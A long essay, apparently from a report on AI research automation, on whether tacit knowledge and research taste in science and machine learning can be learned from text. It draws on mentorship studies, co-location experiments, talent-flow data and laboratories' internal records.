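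The agents had already read the correction that turned out to matter. The paper gives it as +0.02 milliarcseconds, a small number that can still change a distance substantially, because a star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a measured parallax of 0.105 seems to be 1 / 0.105 ≈ 9.5 kiloparsecs away, and adding 0.02 to the parallax reduces that distance to 1 / 0.125 = 8. The agents connected the correction with the final number only after the twelve results showed how much it changed the answer. The paper also didn't explain why one fixed correction was good enough for these stars, or when it wouldn't be.

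Wang and colleagues think an experienced astronomer might have seen the connection at once, but they didn't test any astronomers. They also leave blanks where they should name the models and give the number of runs. Their standard for the *Nature* papers is strict, since a single open choice counts against a paper even if it barely affects the result. Some of the ambiguities they list may come from the software misreading the text. For example, they list whether "1,0243" means 1024³ as an ambiguity, but the software seems to have lost the superscript.

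The match with 2.70 is weak evidence about what the original astronomers did. Twelve answers spread over that range lie about 0.12 apart on average, so one would probably fall near 2.7 by chance.

So public data and computation did not remove the need for unwritten knowledge, but almost everything the agents lacked would fit in a script. The astronomers' script, if it were available, would show what they chose in all three cases, but might not show why. The agents discovered that the correction mattered by running twelve alternatives, much as PaperRepro recovers missing settings from its results. Testing that many alternatives at the bench could have taken months.

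### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with bench work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Both groups worked on a series of biology tasks without human guidance for eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

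Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed three core tasks, which was the main outcome. This difference could easily be chance (*P* = 0.759). The groups didn't differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task either, although the group with language models did better on four of the five.

So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success, or that they cut it by more than half. It also used mid-2025 models, which are well behind those of late 2026. The result fits the idea that bench skills are hard to learn from text, but it doesn't separate manual skill from everything else a beginner lacks. The trial also had no computing group. A fair comparison would give similar novices eight weeks on a machine learning project, with and without language models.

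### When procedures are settled

Collins and colleagues suggest that the important difference between fields is how far their members agree on methods. They call a field hypernormal when its procedures are so settled that almost nobody disputes them. Collins and Thorne add that progress there is limited only by time and resources, because nobody needs creativity or has to persuade anyone. A field gets there in stages:

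1. Its members agree on the basic concepts, then on what would count as a test, then on the best apparatus.
2. They develop a shared language, so that specialists can coordinate work they couldn't do for one another.
3. They come to share the practical skills too, so that anyone can take over anyone else's task with little preparation. At this stage the field is hypernormal.
4. Companies can then do routine parts of the work, later people with no scientific training can do some of it, and eventually machines may.

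Their main example is bench work. Shrager learned much of his molecular biology from textbooks while commuting by train. He took about a year to learn most of the skills he needed to complete an experiment, which he and others in the laboratory then published. Shannon Conley, who studies scientists at work, learned a standard method for copying DNA within days. A leader of the British part of the Human Genome Project recruited people without academic qualifications, choosing them by their school results, an interview and a pipetting test.

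Their opposite example, the search for gravitational waves, involves a great deal of computing. The physicists write their own analysis software instead of handing it to software companies, because writing it properly requires an understanding of physics that is still changing. Yet some of that computing became routine. The first calculation of the waves from two merging black holes took decades, but afterwards the physicists could compute about 250,000 such patterns.

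These examples count against simply ranking computing below laboratory science in tacit knowledge. But a settled procedure can still require tacit knowledge, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. They think newcomers acquire it quickly because everyone around them agrees on what to learn. This may also explain why Shrager, who had a year and experienced colleagues, did well, while most of Hong and colleagues' novices, who had eight weeks and no teacher, didn't finish. However, Shrager already had a doctorate and co-wrote the argument, so we can't infer from his case how quickly most people would learn.

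### Which parts of machine learning fit

Much everyday machine learning looks hypernormal. Researchers broadly agree on how to fine-tune an open model, try a range of learning rates or score a model on a standard test, and most could take over any of these tasks from a colleague.

Jaffe and Sherburn's study provides some evidence that researchers can hand this work to machines. They usually split planning and coding between two roles. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both, its efficiency was 0.80 times that of the best human, compared with 0.84 when it only planned. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so the planner seems to have lost little by not writing the code itself.

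The experts' solutions were also mostly new arrangements of known parts. Jaffe and Sherburn's AI classifier classed 72% of them as combinations of published components, 20% as following an existing recipe, and 8% as changing a component's structure. Collins and colleagues describe much of molecular biology similarly. They say that scientists often assemble existing components and that the difficulty lies in the amount of work.

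But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that ran on one processor and could be scored reliably, usually in less than ten minutes. They warn that research at the largest companies lacks these advantages. There, researchers may have to invent the measure of success, and they can reasonably disagree about whether it captures what they want.

### Know-how about the largest training runs

The argument that machine learning carries little tacit knowledge is weakest for the largest models. A team can retrain a small model overnight to test another setting, but a company can't repeat a run that occupies thousands of processors for months for the same purpose. Few people take part in such large runs, and those who do may see only a handful in a career.

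Some problems also rarely arise at a smaller scale. Suppose a processor fails once every five years on average. Someone using one processor for a month will probably not see a failure, but a run on 10,000 processors will average 10,000 / (5 × 365) ≈ 5.5 failures a day. Engineers must learn which failures the software can handle, how often to save the model, and when a sudden rise in its error means going back to an earlier copy. Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B shows engineers making such decisions, but that model dates from 2022.

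Companies also have good reasons to keep this knowledge secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Researchers in 12 interviews mentioned protecting a competitive advantage as a reason. They were talking about models, but the same motive applies to the know-how behind them. Several also doubted that secrets would last, partly because employees change companies.

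In Collins's terms, most of this is relational tacit knowledge, because people could state it if they were willing. Nobody seems to have studied it the way Collins studied the laser builders, so we don't know how much the engineers have written down privately or how much a newcomer could learn from small runs.

### Reading a loss curve

The filtering team's most experienced member distrusted a loss curve, the plot of a model's error during training, but could not say why. A chemist may recognize a bad sample in the same way.

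The computer records the whole curve as numbers, so a model can have exactly the same information as the expert, whereas a chemist may notice a smell or a slight cloudiness that nobody records. It should therefore be easier to collect labelled examples for teaching a model to read curves than for teaching it the chemist's skill.

Agents don't yet use such curves as freely as people might. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the AI planner could watch the measurements during a run and cancel it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea partway and usually cancelled only for bugs, partly because it put several training runs into one experiment. But when the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down in advance what would make it stop. Some of the skill can evidently be written as explicit rules, though the study didn't test whether the rules were good.

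Models are also getting better at predicting results before a run. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the earlier scores. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

### Whether code makes taste easier to learn

None of this is a reason to expect that choosing a question is less tacit in machine learning. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected that having good ideas would be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

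One professor disagreed that there was such an obstacle. He described AI research as a "humongous search" through the choices that affect a model, and he expected that enough computing power would automate it. If he is right, nearly all of machine learning could become hypernormal. A doctoral student replied, in effect, that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will transform the field. He added that most ideas are mediocre, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few important ones, and that models tend to learn what is typical.

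These opinions are more than a year old, and Field and colleagues asked about automation, not how researchers acquire their judgment. The professor's argument also assumes that someone has already decided what the search should improve. The filtering team can use fast computers to find out which filter raises a test score, but not whether that score was worth raising.

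## Whether mentors pass on scientific taste

If taste passes from master to apprentice, as Polanyi and Kuhn thought, students of scientists with good taste should choose better problems than equally able students trained elsewhere. Students of successful scientists do tend to succeed, but it's hard to show that this is because they learned to choose good problems.

Suppose 1,000 students start doctorates and 100 of them are exceptional. An exceptional student has a 10% chance of winning a major prize and any other student has a 1% chance, no matter who trains them. Famous scientists have their pick of students and take on 50, of whom 40 are exceptional. On average, 8.2% of their students will win a prize, compared with 1.6% of everyone else's. The famous scientists' students are about five times as likely to win, even though their mentors had no effect on their chances.

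A student can also benefit from a famous adviser without acquiring taste. *Mentoring Experiences of Aging and Disability Rehabilitation Researchers* lists sponsorship, protection and visibility among the things mentors provide, alongside coaching and acting as a role model. A reader's comment on *teaching the unteachable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds better equipment, freedom from teaching duties and the confidence to take risks. Students also learn how to carry out research, which could raise their output even if they choose dull problems.

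### Nobel laureates and their teachers

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked as students or junior colleagues under other laureates. She interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. They said they had learned from their masters how to think about a problem, how good the work had to be, and which problems were important, and that facts were the least important thing they had learned.

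The laureates' testimony is directly about taste, but they were recalling events from decades earlier and knew how well their careers had turned out. For comparison, we would need to hear from equally able students of the same masters who never won a prize. Zuckerman also stressed that masters and apprentices chose each other. A student who can tell which scientist is doing the most important work, perhaps years before a prize committee recognizes it, already has some taste.

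*Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* describes a later analysis in *Nature* that placed 702 of 736 laureates in one connected academic family. But academic families merge as one traces them back. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biochemist Christian de Duve described a chart in Giessen that traces laureates back to the chemist Justus von Liebig, who died before the prizes existed. Without knowing how many ordinary scientists belong to the same family, we can't tell whether the laureates' ancestry is unusual.

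### Early students and late students

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used records of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each mathematician went on to train, a number that rises with publications and is much higher among members of the US National Academy of Sciences. They then compared the real network of mentors and students with 1,000 shuffled versions, which changed who had trained whom but kept everyone's graduation date and number of students.

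Mathematicians who trained at least ten students may have affected their early and late students very differently. Students from the first third of these mentors' careers went on to train 29% more students than expected from the shuffled trees, while students from the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mathematicians who trained fewer than three students trained 37% more than expected.

If advisers simply passed on their judgment, their last students should have done at least as well as their first, because the advisers had more experience by then. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy advisers may spend less time on each student, or that ambitious students may seek advisers out early in their careers. The data don't show which explanation is right. The number of students someone trains is also a very indirect measure of taste, since it depends on funding and staying in academia.

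A much larger study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), also compared advisers at different ages, using 250,838 pairs of advisers and students at 312 American universities. Students of early-career advisers published more, were cited more and had 27.5% higher odds of a faculty job than students of late-career advisers. Students of late-career advisers scored slightly higher on disruption, which measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing the older work it builds on.

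Hong, Liu and Ni suggest that senior scientists' interest in breakthroughs can cultivate research taste, but they didn't measure taste. The difference in disruption was only 0.006, and it stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for how disruptive the advisers' own papers were. That could mean that students learned to look for the kind of problem their advisers liked, or that they worked on problems their advisers had chosen.

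Students seem to pick up some habits from their advisers. In a study of 13.7 million publications, *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026), Lazebnik and Rosenfeld detected an adviser's influence on a scientist's early writing style. But a student could adopt her adviser's writing style without acquiring the adviser's scientific taste.

### Combining two mentors' ideas

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, looked at what students did with their mentors' ideas. They studied 18,856 life scientists, each with one mentor during the doctorate and another during a postdoc. A program compared the wording of abstracts to estimate how similar the three people's research was, leaving out papers they had written together. The study counted scientists as successful if they later trained at least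 one student or postdoctoral researcher, and 60% never did.

Scientists were more likely to succeed if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors worked on different things and their own work resembled both mentors' work. This result is closer to taste than a count of publications is, because seeing how two bodies of work fit together is a judgment about what to study. But resemblance to the doctoral mentor added nothing in a model that included all the factors. The number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained contributed almost five times as much to the model's fit as the difference between the two mentors' research did. A mentor with many former trainees may have better judgment, or just more money and contacts.

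Curious students may also seek out dissimilar mentors, in which case the curiosity came first. The strategy is risky, too. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields and found that having supervisors with different expertise raised the chance of later training many students, but also the chance of training none.

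### Mentors who had not yet won a prize

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is the most careful attempt to compare similar students. The researchers used records of 37,157 scientists and grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including field, citations, publications and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Of the winner's students, the researchers counted only those who graduated before the prize, when the mentor's record was still similar to the others' in the group.

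The table shows how much more likely these students were to succeed than students of the matched mentors. The adjusted figures account for factors such as the student's own citations and co-authors.

| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Both of these, and in the top 25% of the field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

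The raw ratios probably exaggerate what mentors contributed, but the adjusted ratios may understate it. A mentor who teaches a student to choose good problems should also raise the student's citations, and the adjustment removes that part of the benefit.

The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups were equally talented. But for about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, averaging 28 a year against the other group's 37. They pulled ahead only later. Perhaps they had learned to work on harder problems, which take longer to yield results. Or they may have preferred such problems from the start and picked a mentor who shared that preference. Matching mentors on their citations doesn't rule out that students chose them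 for their taste.

Prestige is another possible explanation. Some students had left graduate school at least ten years before their mentor won, and the mentor could then nominate them for prizes. Members of the National Academy elect new members, and in the adjusted model, having a mentor in the Academy roughly doubled a student's odds of election. That was a bigger advantage than having a future prizewinner as a mentor.

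The study's best evidence that mentors pass on taste is that students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. If students had only inherited a fashionable subject, we would expect the opposite. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mentors passed on tacit knowledge that works on any topic, such as how to select a problem, frame a question or reply to reviewers. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that the student has to take this knowledge and break new ground with it. But the researchers didn't measure any of these abilities, and a student who already had good judgment would also be more likely to leave her mentor's topic.

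### Departments that lost their best mathematicians

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies a case in which students lost their advisers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, mostly because they were Jewish. They had produced 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

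Waldinger followed all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations for work published before the dismissals, so the measure changed only when professors left or joined. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost good mathematicians with the change elsewhere in the same years. The table shows the estimated effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation.

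| Student outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and selection is a much less likely explanation for them than in the other studies. Times Higher Education reports that the dismissals did the most harm to students of highly cited professors. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a department didn't affect its professors' productivity. We would expect this if good colleagues teach beginners things that established researchers already know. Waldinger's own explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university,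 so the benefit the students lost could have been contacts.

Even if the students lost something intellectual, it may have been a source of good problems rather than a teacher of taste. A professor who gives her student an excellent problem is using her own judgment, and the student may publish in a top journal without learning how to find the next one. The effects on citations and professorships lasted for decades, but a strong dissertation can itself launch a career. Waldinger's study therefore deals well with selection but not with who chose the problem. Ma and colleagues' study is weaker on selection but better on who chose the problem, because a student who works on a new topic presumably did most of the choosing.

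A newer study of economists found much weaker effects. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) examined about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities. Students of prolific advisers published more, but those advisers may simply attract the best students from their colleagues, in which case hiring them wouldn't raise the school's average. Angrist and Diederichs therefore tested whether a school's graduates did better when it employed more prolific advisers, and found much less evidence that they did. That evidence was mostly for an effect of the advisers' own research output. Losing one prolific adviser may do little harm to a department that has many, whereas Göttingen lost most of its mathematicians at once.

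Angrist and Diederichs also found that students did better when their research was close to their adviser's, which seems to contradict Ma and colleagues. The two findings may apply to different career stages. Angrist and Diederichs mostly followed graduates for six years, whereas prizes and Academy elections often come decades later. A student might do best by learning on her adviser's problems and then choosing her own.

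### Correcting a choice as the student makes it

Having a mentor helps only a little on average. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a review of 166 studies in which the correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19. Squaring that correlation shows that mentoring accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in success. The benefit presumably depends on what the mentor does.

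A mentor, unlike a book, can correct a particular choice while the student can still change it. Suppose the newest member of the filtering team sees the four-point gain on the reading test and wants to start training larger models. An experienced colleague tells her to wait, because only one test improved and leaked questions would produce this pattern. Checking for leaks takes an afternoon, while the larger runs would take two weeks. A textbook could also warn her about leaked questions, but it couldn't tell her to suspect them in this case. She also hears her colleague's reasoning before the check is done, so she can later compare the prediction with the result.

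Students may learn taste from someone other than their official adviser. In a study published in 2019, David Feldon and colleagues scored the research writing of 336 American doctoral students in biology over several years. The advisers' mentoring didn't significantly predict whether a student's skills improved. But when postdoctoral researchers and senior students took an active part in laboratory discussions, junior students were more than four times as likely to improve. The scores covered research skills in general, not taste.

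All of this could perhaps be done in writing. A student could write down what she plans to do next, what else she considered and why, and her adviser could reply with reasons. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly recommends that students list research ideas and ask a mentor to score each one. Stanford's Marin project also works partly this way, with public criticism of planned experiments. These examples show that people can give written feedback on research choices, but not that it teaches as well as working side by side.

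Written feedback would also leave a record. A student who wrote up three decisions a week for 48 weeks a year would have 720 after five years, and twenty students would have 14,400. That is slightly more than the 13,271 decisions that Gong, Gu and colleagues extracted from code histories. Each student record would also include the rejected options and an expert's reasons, but someone would still need to add how the decision turned out.

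The main weakness of written feedback is that a student can only ask about choices she knows she is making. If she doesn't notice that an error curve is too smooth, she won't mention it in her note, but a colleague looking at her screen might notice it. A research agent could attach every log and plot, but then someone would have to read them all.

A training programme could test how much this matters. Ma and colleagues say that researchers can't assign students to mentors at random, because it might harm the students' careers. Assigning different kinds of feedback would be easier. One group could receive written reasons for each verdict on their plans, another only the verdicts, and a third could discuss the plans in person. Every student would then choose among the same unfamiliar projects, and judges who didn't know which group each student was in would rate the choices. Nobody seems to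 have run this experiment.

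## How research know-how spreads through informal contact

Researchers learn a great deal from colleagues at other institutions, often long before anything is published. In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price called a scattered group of such colleagues an invisible college. He borrowed the term from the circle around Robert Boyle, whose members met before they helped found the Royal Society. Members of an invisible college know one another, go to the same conferences and share work before they publish it.

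Some of this exchange has always been in writing. In 1966, Price and Donald Beaver described a group of biochemists studying how cells make ATP. Gilbert and Mulkay later interviewed researchers working on the same subject. Members of the group sent unpublished papers to the US National Institutes of Health, which mailed copies to the rest of the group. The scheme ended in 1967, after journals objected to publishing papers that had already circulated. The sociologist Diana Crane, who wrote the best-known book on invisible colleges (1972), asked researchers whom they talked to about current work and who had influenced their choice of problems. She found that a few very productive people linked most of the rest.

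Suppose someone on the filtering team has a friend at another university, who tells her three things over dinner. The friend's group spent a month training a model on easy pages first and saw no improvement. One laboratory's scores on the reading test are always too high because of how it formats the questions. Another team will release a much larger set of filtered pages in six weeks. The first would save the team ten runs, the second would help it decide which results to trust, and the third might lead it to choose another project. These are pieces of information rather than judgment, so a researcher can appear to have excellent taste partly because she is well informed, and a model with the same information might choose just as well.

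Informal contact also spreads knowledge of how to carry out a technique. According to *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026), recombinant DNA, the technique of joining pieces of DNA from different sources, spread slowly at first because people had to learn it directly from experienced practitioners.

### Neighbours by accident

In the 1970s, Thomas Allen of MIT found that technical communication between engineers fell steeply as the distance between them grew, and that about 50 metres was the limit for weekly contact. But companies usually seat people near the colleagues they need to talk to, so we can't tell from Allen's data how much distance itself matters. Allen also found that a few "gatekeepers", whom managers often overlooked, passed ideas to the people who needed them.

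The removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris provided a better test. From 1997, a separate public body moved laboratories around the campus, often at short notice and with little regard for which neighbours the laboratories wanted. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) compared pairs of laboratories before and after these moves. The moves weren't strictly random, since laboratories with little equipment went first. But pairs hadn't begun to work together more before they became neighbours, which suggests that they hadn't arranged to be moved together.

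The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs. Catalini reports that new neighbours became 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together, though joint papers were still rare and the increase took at least two years to appear. The increase was clearest among laboratories whose earlier papers shared few keywords or references, and whose members were therefore less likely to have met at conferences or read each other's work.

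Catalini also compared the references in papers that the laboratories wrote separately. The references grew more alike after the laboratories had been neighbours for two or more years, and less alike after they separated. This measure is closer to research taste than a count of joint papers, because references show what a laboratory's members read and what they think their work is about. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to spend his career on statistics until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's. Solow said the office and their friendship "had a major influence on the direction my career took".

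### Know-how, new partners or motivation

Contact could improve research in at least three ways. People may pass on know-how and ideas, meet partners they would never have looked for, or work harder because capable colleagues are nearby. In all three cases, new neighbours should do better. The expected effects of separating neighbours differ more, so Catalini's study is the most useful for distinguishing between the three explanations.

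| Explanation | What should happen after separation | What Catalini found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance meetings create new pairs | Pairs that have already met keep working together | No statistically significant fall in joint work |
| Neighbours pass on knowledge | The laboratories' separate papers drift apart | Their references became less alike |
| Company motivates people | Work becomes less ambitious or less careful | Fewer of the joint papers were among the most cited |

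Catalini concludes that meeting matters most for who works with whom, but his imprecise estimates weaken the evidence for this. In one version of his analysis, the estimated fall in joint work after separation is about 36%, which he couldn't distinguish from no change.

The drift in references is good evidence that neighbours pass on knowledge, since working harder wouldn't make anyone cite their neighbours' literature. However, a laboratory that moves away also gets new neighbours, who may shift its reading towards other literature. And references can't show whether anyone learned a bench technique.

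Motivation is the hardest effect to isolate. Joint papers by neighbours were 1.36 times more likely to be in the most cited quarter, which Catalini attributes to easier coordination. Neighbours could also have motivated each other to do better work, but he didn't test for this. An experiment could seat researchers beside hard-working people in unrelated fields, who have little to teach them. If the researchers' output still rose, motivation would be the likelier cause.

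### Ninety minutes in the same room

In a randomised experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues assigned researchers at an information event at Harvard Medical School to different rooms for 90 minutes. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) reports that participants were then 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from the same room than with someone from a different one. The meeting itself probably made the difference, because 90 minutes is too short to teach much know-how.

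Campos and colleagues studied the effects of cancelling the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in August 2012. The association called it off less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because a hurricane was approaching New Orleans. The researchers knew who would have attended because the programme was already public. They compared these people's later joint papers with those of participants from other years, and with those of participants in a similar conference that had gone ahead. The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant, and the fall was among co-authors at different institutions. The partnerships that did form published in journals ranked about five places lower on average.

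Campos and colleagues think that conferences mainly help people find better partners. They can't tell much about how conferences help existing partners, because they left out pairs who were presenting a paper together. The meeting was also a job market, so its cancellation may have affected collaboration in that way too.

The same cancellation also affected how much papers were read and cited. According to *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, presenting a paper at the conference brought it 15 to 17 more downloads within two years and raised its chance of being cited by five percentage points. Authors had written the papers either way, so conferences are partly useful because they help people choose which existing papers to pay attention to. A model that can process every paper still needs a way to determine how much weight to give each one.

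Most meetings between researchers do not lead to collaboration. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) examines four conferences, each with fewer than 70 people, where organisers recorded who took part in which discussions. Fifty-two groups of three went on to collaborate, and the other 113,908 possible groups of three did not. In business, contact seems to matter more for starting relationships than for keeping them. In *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026), Chen, Inoue and colleagues used phone locations to estimate how often workers from different parts of Tokyo were in the same place. A doubling of the chance of meeting was associated with 1.9% higher odds that firms in the two places would begin trading the next year, but had no consistent link with whether existing trade ended. This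 is a correlation, and it concerns trade rather than research.

### Who has the idea in a remote team

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) used 20 million papers to compare teams in one city with teams spread over several. The share of disruptive papers, meaning those that later work mostly cites without also citing their references, fell from 28% when authors were in the same city to 22% when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. But after accounting for differences such as field, period, team size and the individual authors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%.

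The researchers also examined 89,575 papers that included statements of what each author contributed. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with people in their own city, and 51% of the time when they worked remotely. Their share of the experimental work hardly changed. Distance may make it harder to develop a vague idea together, or remote colleagues may join a project for a skill it needs after someone else has had the idea.

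Junior researchers may lose the most from remote collaboration. In teams based in one city, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, whatever the gap between their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A student who joins a remote project to analyse data may therefore get less practice in choosing what to study.

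The disadvantage of distance may not be permanent. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams whose members started in one institution and later split up. After a split, a team was about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average chance of roughly 10%. In the 2010s this disadvantage shrank and then became an advantage. The researchers credit better tools, such as video calls and the workplace chat program Slack, and found that distance mattered less where broadband was better. If they are right, some of what colleagues once had to say in person now passes through calls and messages that a computer can record.

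The pandemic offers a test of whether face-to-face contact matters, but the results are hard to interpret. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.6 million preprints in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*. After 2020, authors worked with more distant colleagues and their preprints received fewer citations in the first year, even when papers about COVID-19 were excluded. Venturini and colleagues attribute the drop in citations to the loss of face-to-face contact. But nearly everyone went remote at once, so they had no comparison group, and Lin and colleagues had found that citations rise with distance. Venturini and colleagues also acknowledge that publication records can't capture informal mentorship or the early development of ideas.

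### When researchers change employer

A new employee can bring years of experience, including things she would never have thought to mention at a conference. British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser partly by exchanging staff. Employers can't easily prevent know-how from leaving with their staff. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that secrecy agreements may protect specific information, but trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill.

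AI workers change firms often, and a small share of firms hires a growing proportion of those who move. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. The 10% of firms that hired the most took 55.8% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. When a firm became more central in this network by one standard deviation, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. Li and colleagues suggest that central firms get earlier access to know-how, but investors may also like firms that attract talent. The data cover anyone whose job description mentioned AI, not only researchers.

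*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reports that hiring AI workers from other firms brings productivity gains two to three times larger than hiring other IT workers does. The gains were largest when the workers came from firms that had few layers of management and experimented regularly. This fits the idea that people carry practices with them, but productivity gains are only indirect evidence that any specific method spread.

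*Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI as an example of turnover that causes a laboratory to lose much of its operational understanding. Several of those founders had written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as developers add data and computing power. Because the paper was public, we can't infer from Anthropic's later success how much unpublished knowledge the founders brought with them.

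A direct test would start with a method that one laboratory used for a year or more before anyone published it. If laboratories that hired its staff adopted the method sooner than similar laboratories that hired none, the staff probably brought the method with them. Outsiders would need access to private code to run this test, and none of these studies had that access.

### Which conversations leave a public record

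Machine learning researchers now hold many informal discussions in public. In June 2023, someone using the name bloc97 posted on Reddit a small change to how Llama models encode the position of each word, which let the models read longer texts without further training. Other people tried it and reported their results, and within about two months bloc97 and three colleagues had released a paper on an improved version. In Price's day, researchers would have had that exchange in letters and hallway conversations, and a model could not have learned from it.

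The largest companies, by contrast, have become less open. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that insights into better algorithms increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. As a result, public discussion covers models that people can run themselves in more detail than the largest training runs.

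| Channel | Public record | What a model would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Yes | Most abandoned attempts |
| Blogs, forums and social media | Mostly, though some sites restrict or charge for use in training | Ideas the writer thought too dull or too valuable to post |
| Open chat servers | Partly, since anyone may join but web crawlers often can't read them | Who the speakers are and why others trust them |
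| Conference talks | Sometimes, as slides or video | The conversation afterwards |
| Email and private messages | No, though the text exists | Nearly everything |
| Meals, corridors and phone calls | No, unless someone records them | Everything |
| A new colleague | Only in what she later writes or builds | Which habits she brought with her |

People are also willing to say different things in these channels. A researcher may happily post that an idea failed, especially if the failure is funny or surprising. She is much less likely to say publicly that a rival's results can't be trusted, since she may be wrong and the rival may review her next paper. Such warnings are a good reason to treat private messages as conversation, as Collins and Thorne do.

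News about upcoming work has a different problem because it goes out of date. A rumour that another team will publish in six weeks is useless by the time a developer has trained and released a model. The model could still learn how a team should respond to such a rumour, but only if the record also included what the team that heard it had planned, what it did instead and how that turned out.

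## Whether laboratories' internal records could fill the gap

AI laboratories keep a lot of unpublished writing, including logs of abandoned runs, arguments about odd results and private warnings about other people's work. They can train models on this material without a publisher's permission. If it contains much of the judgment missing from published work, the largest laboratories have training data that nobody else can get.

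### What a laboratory records by default

The usual records of a software company each supply part of what a model would need to learn from a decision.

| Record | What it adds to the published paper | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Every run with its settings and results, including failures and runs spoiled by bugs | The reason for each run, and ideas nobody ran |
| Code review | Rejected changes and the objections to them | Any argument about whether the work was worth doing |
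| Chat | Doubts about a result, often from the day it came in | The outcome, which may appear months later in another channel |
| Design documents | The plan, the alternatives and the expected result | Small projects, and doubts that might have cost the author her approval |
| Recorded meetings | Spoken reasons for dropping an idea | Sketches on the whiteboard and the conversation afterwards |
| Transcripts of work with AI agents | What the researcher saw, asked for and corrected, in order | Why she chose the problem before she opened the session |

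The transcripts may be the most useful, because they often contain a choice and its result in the same file. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an August 2026 essay from an investment firm, contrasts this with biology, where people reason in hallways and on whiteboards and the outcome arrives weeks later somewhere else. Working with agents also moves some conversation into writing. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an employee recalls that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now ask Claude. The employee regrets the lost contact, but these requests now leave transcripts.

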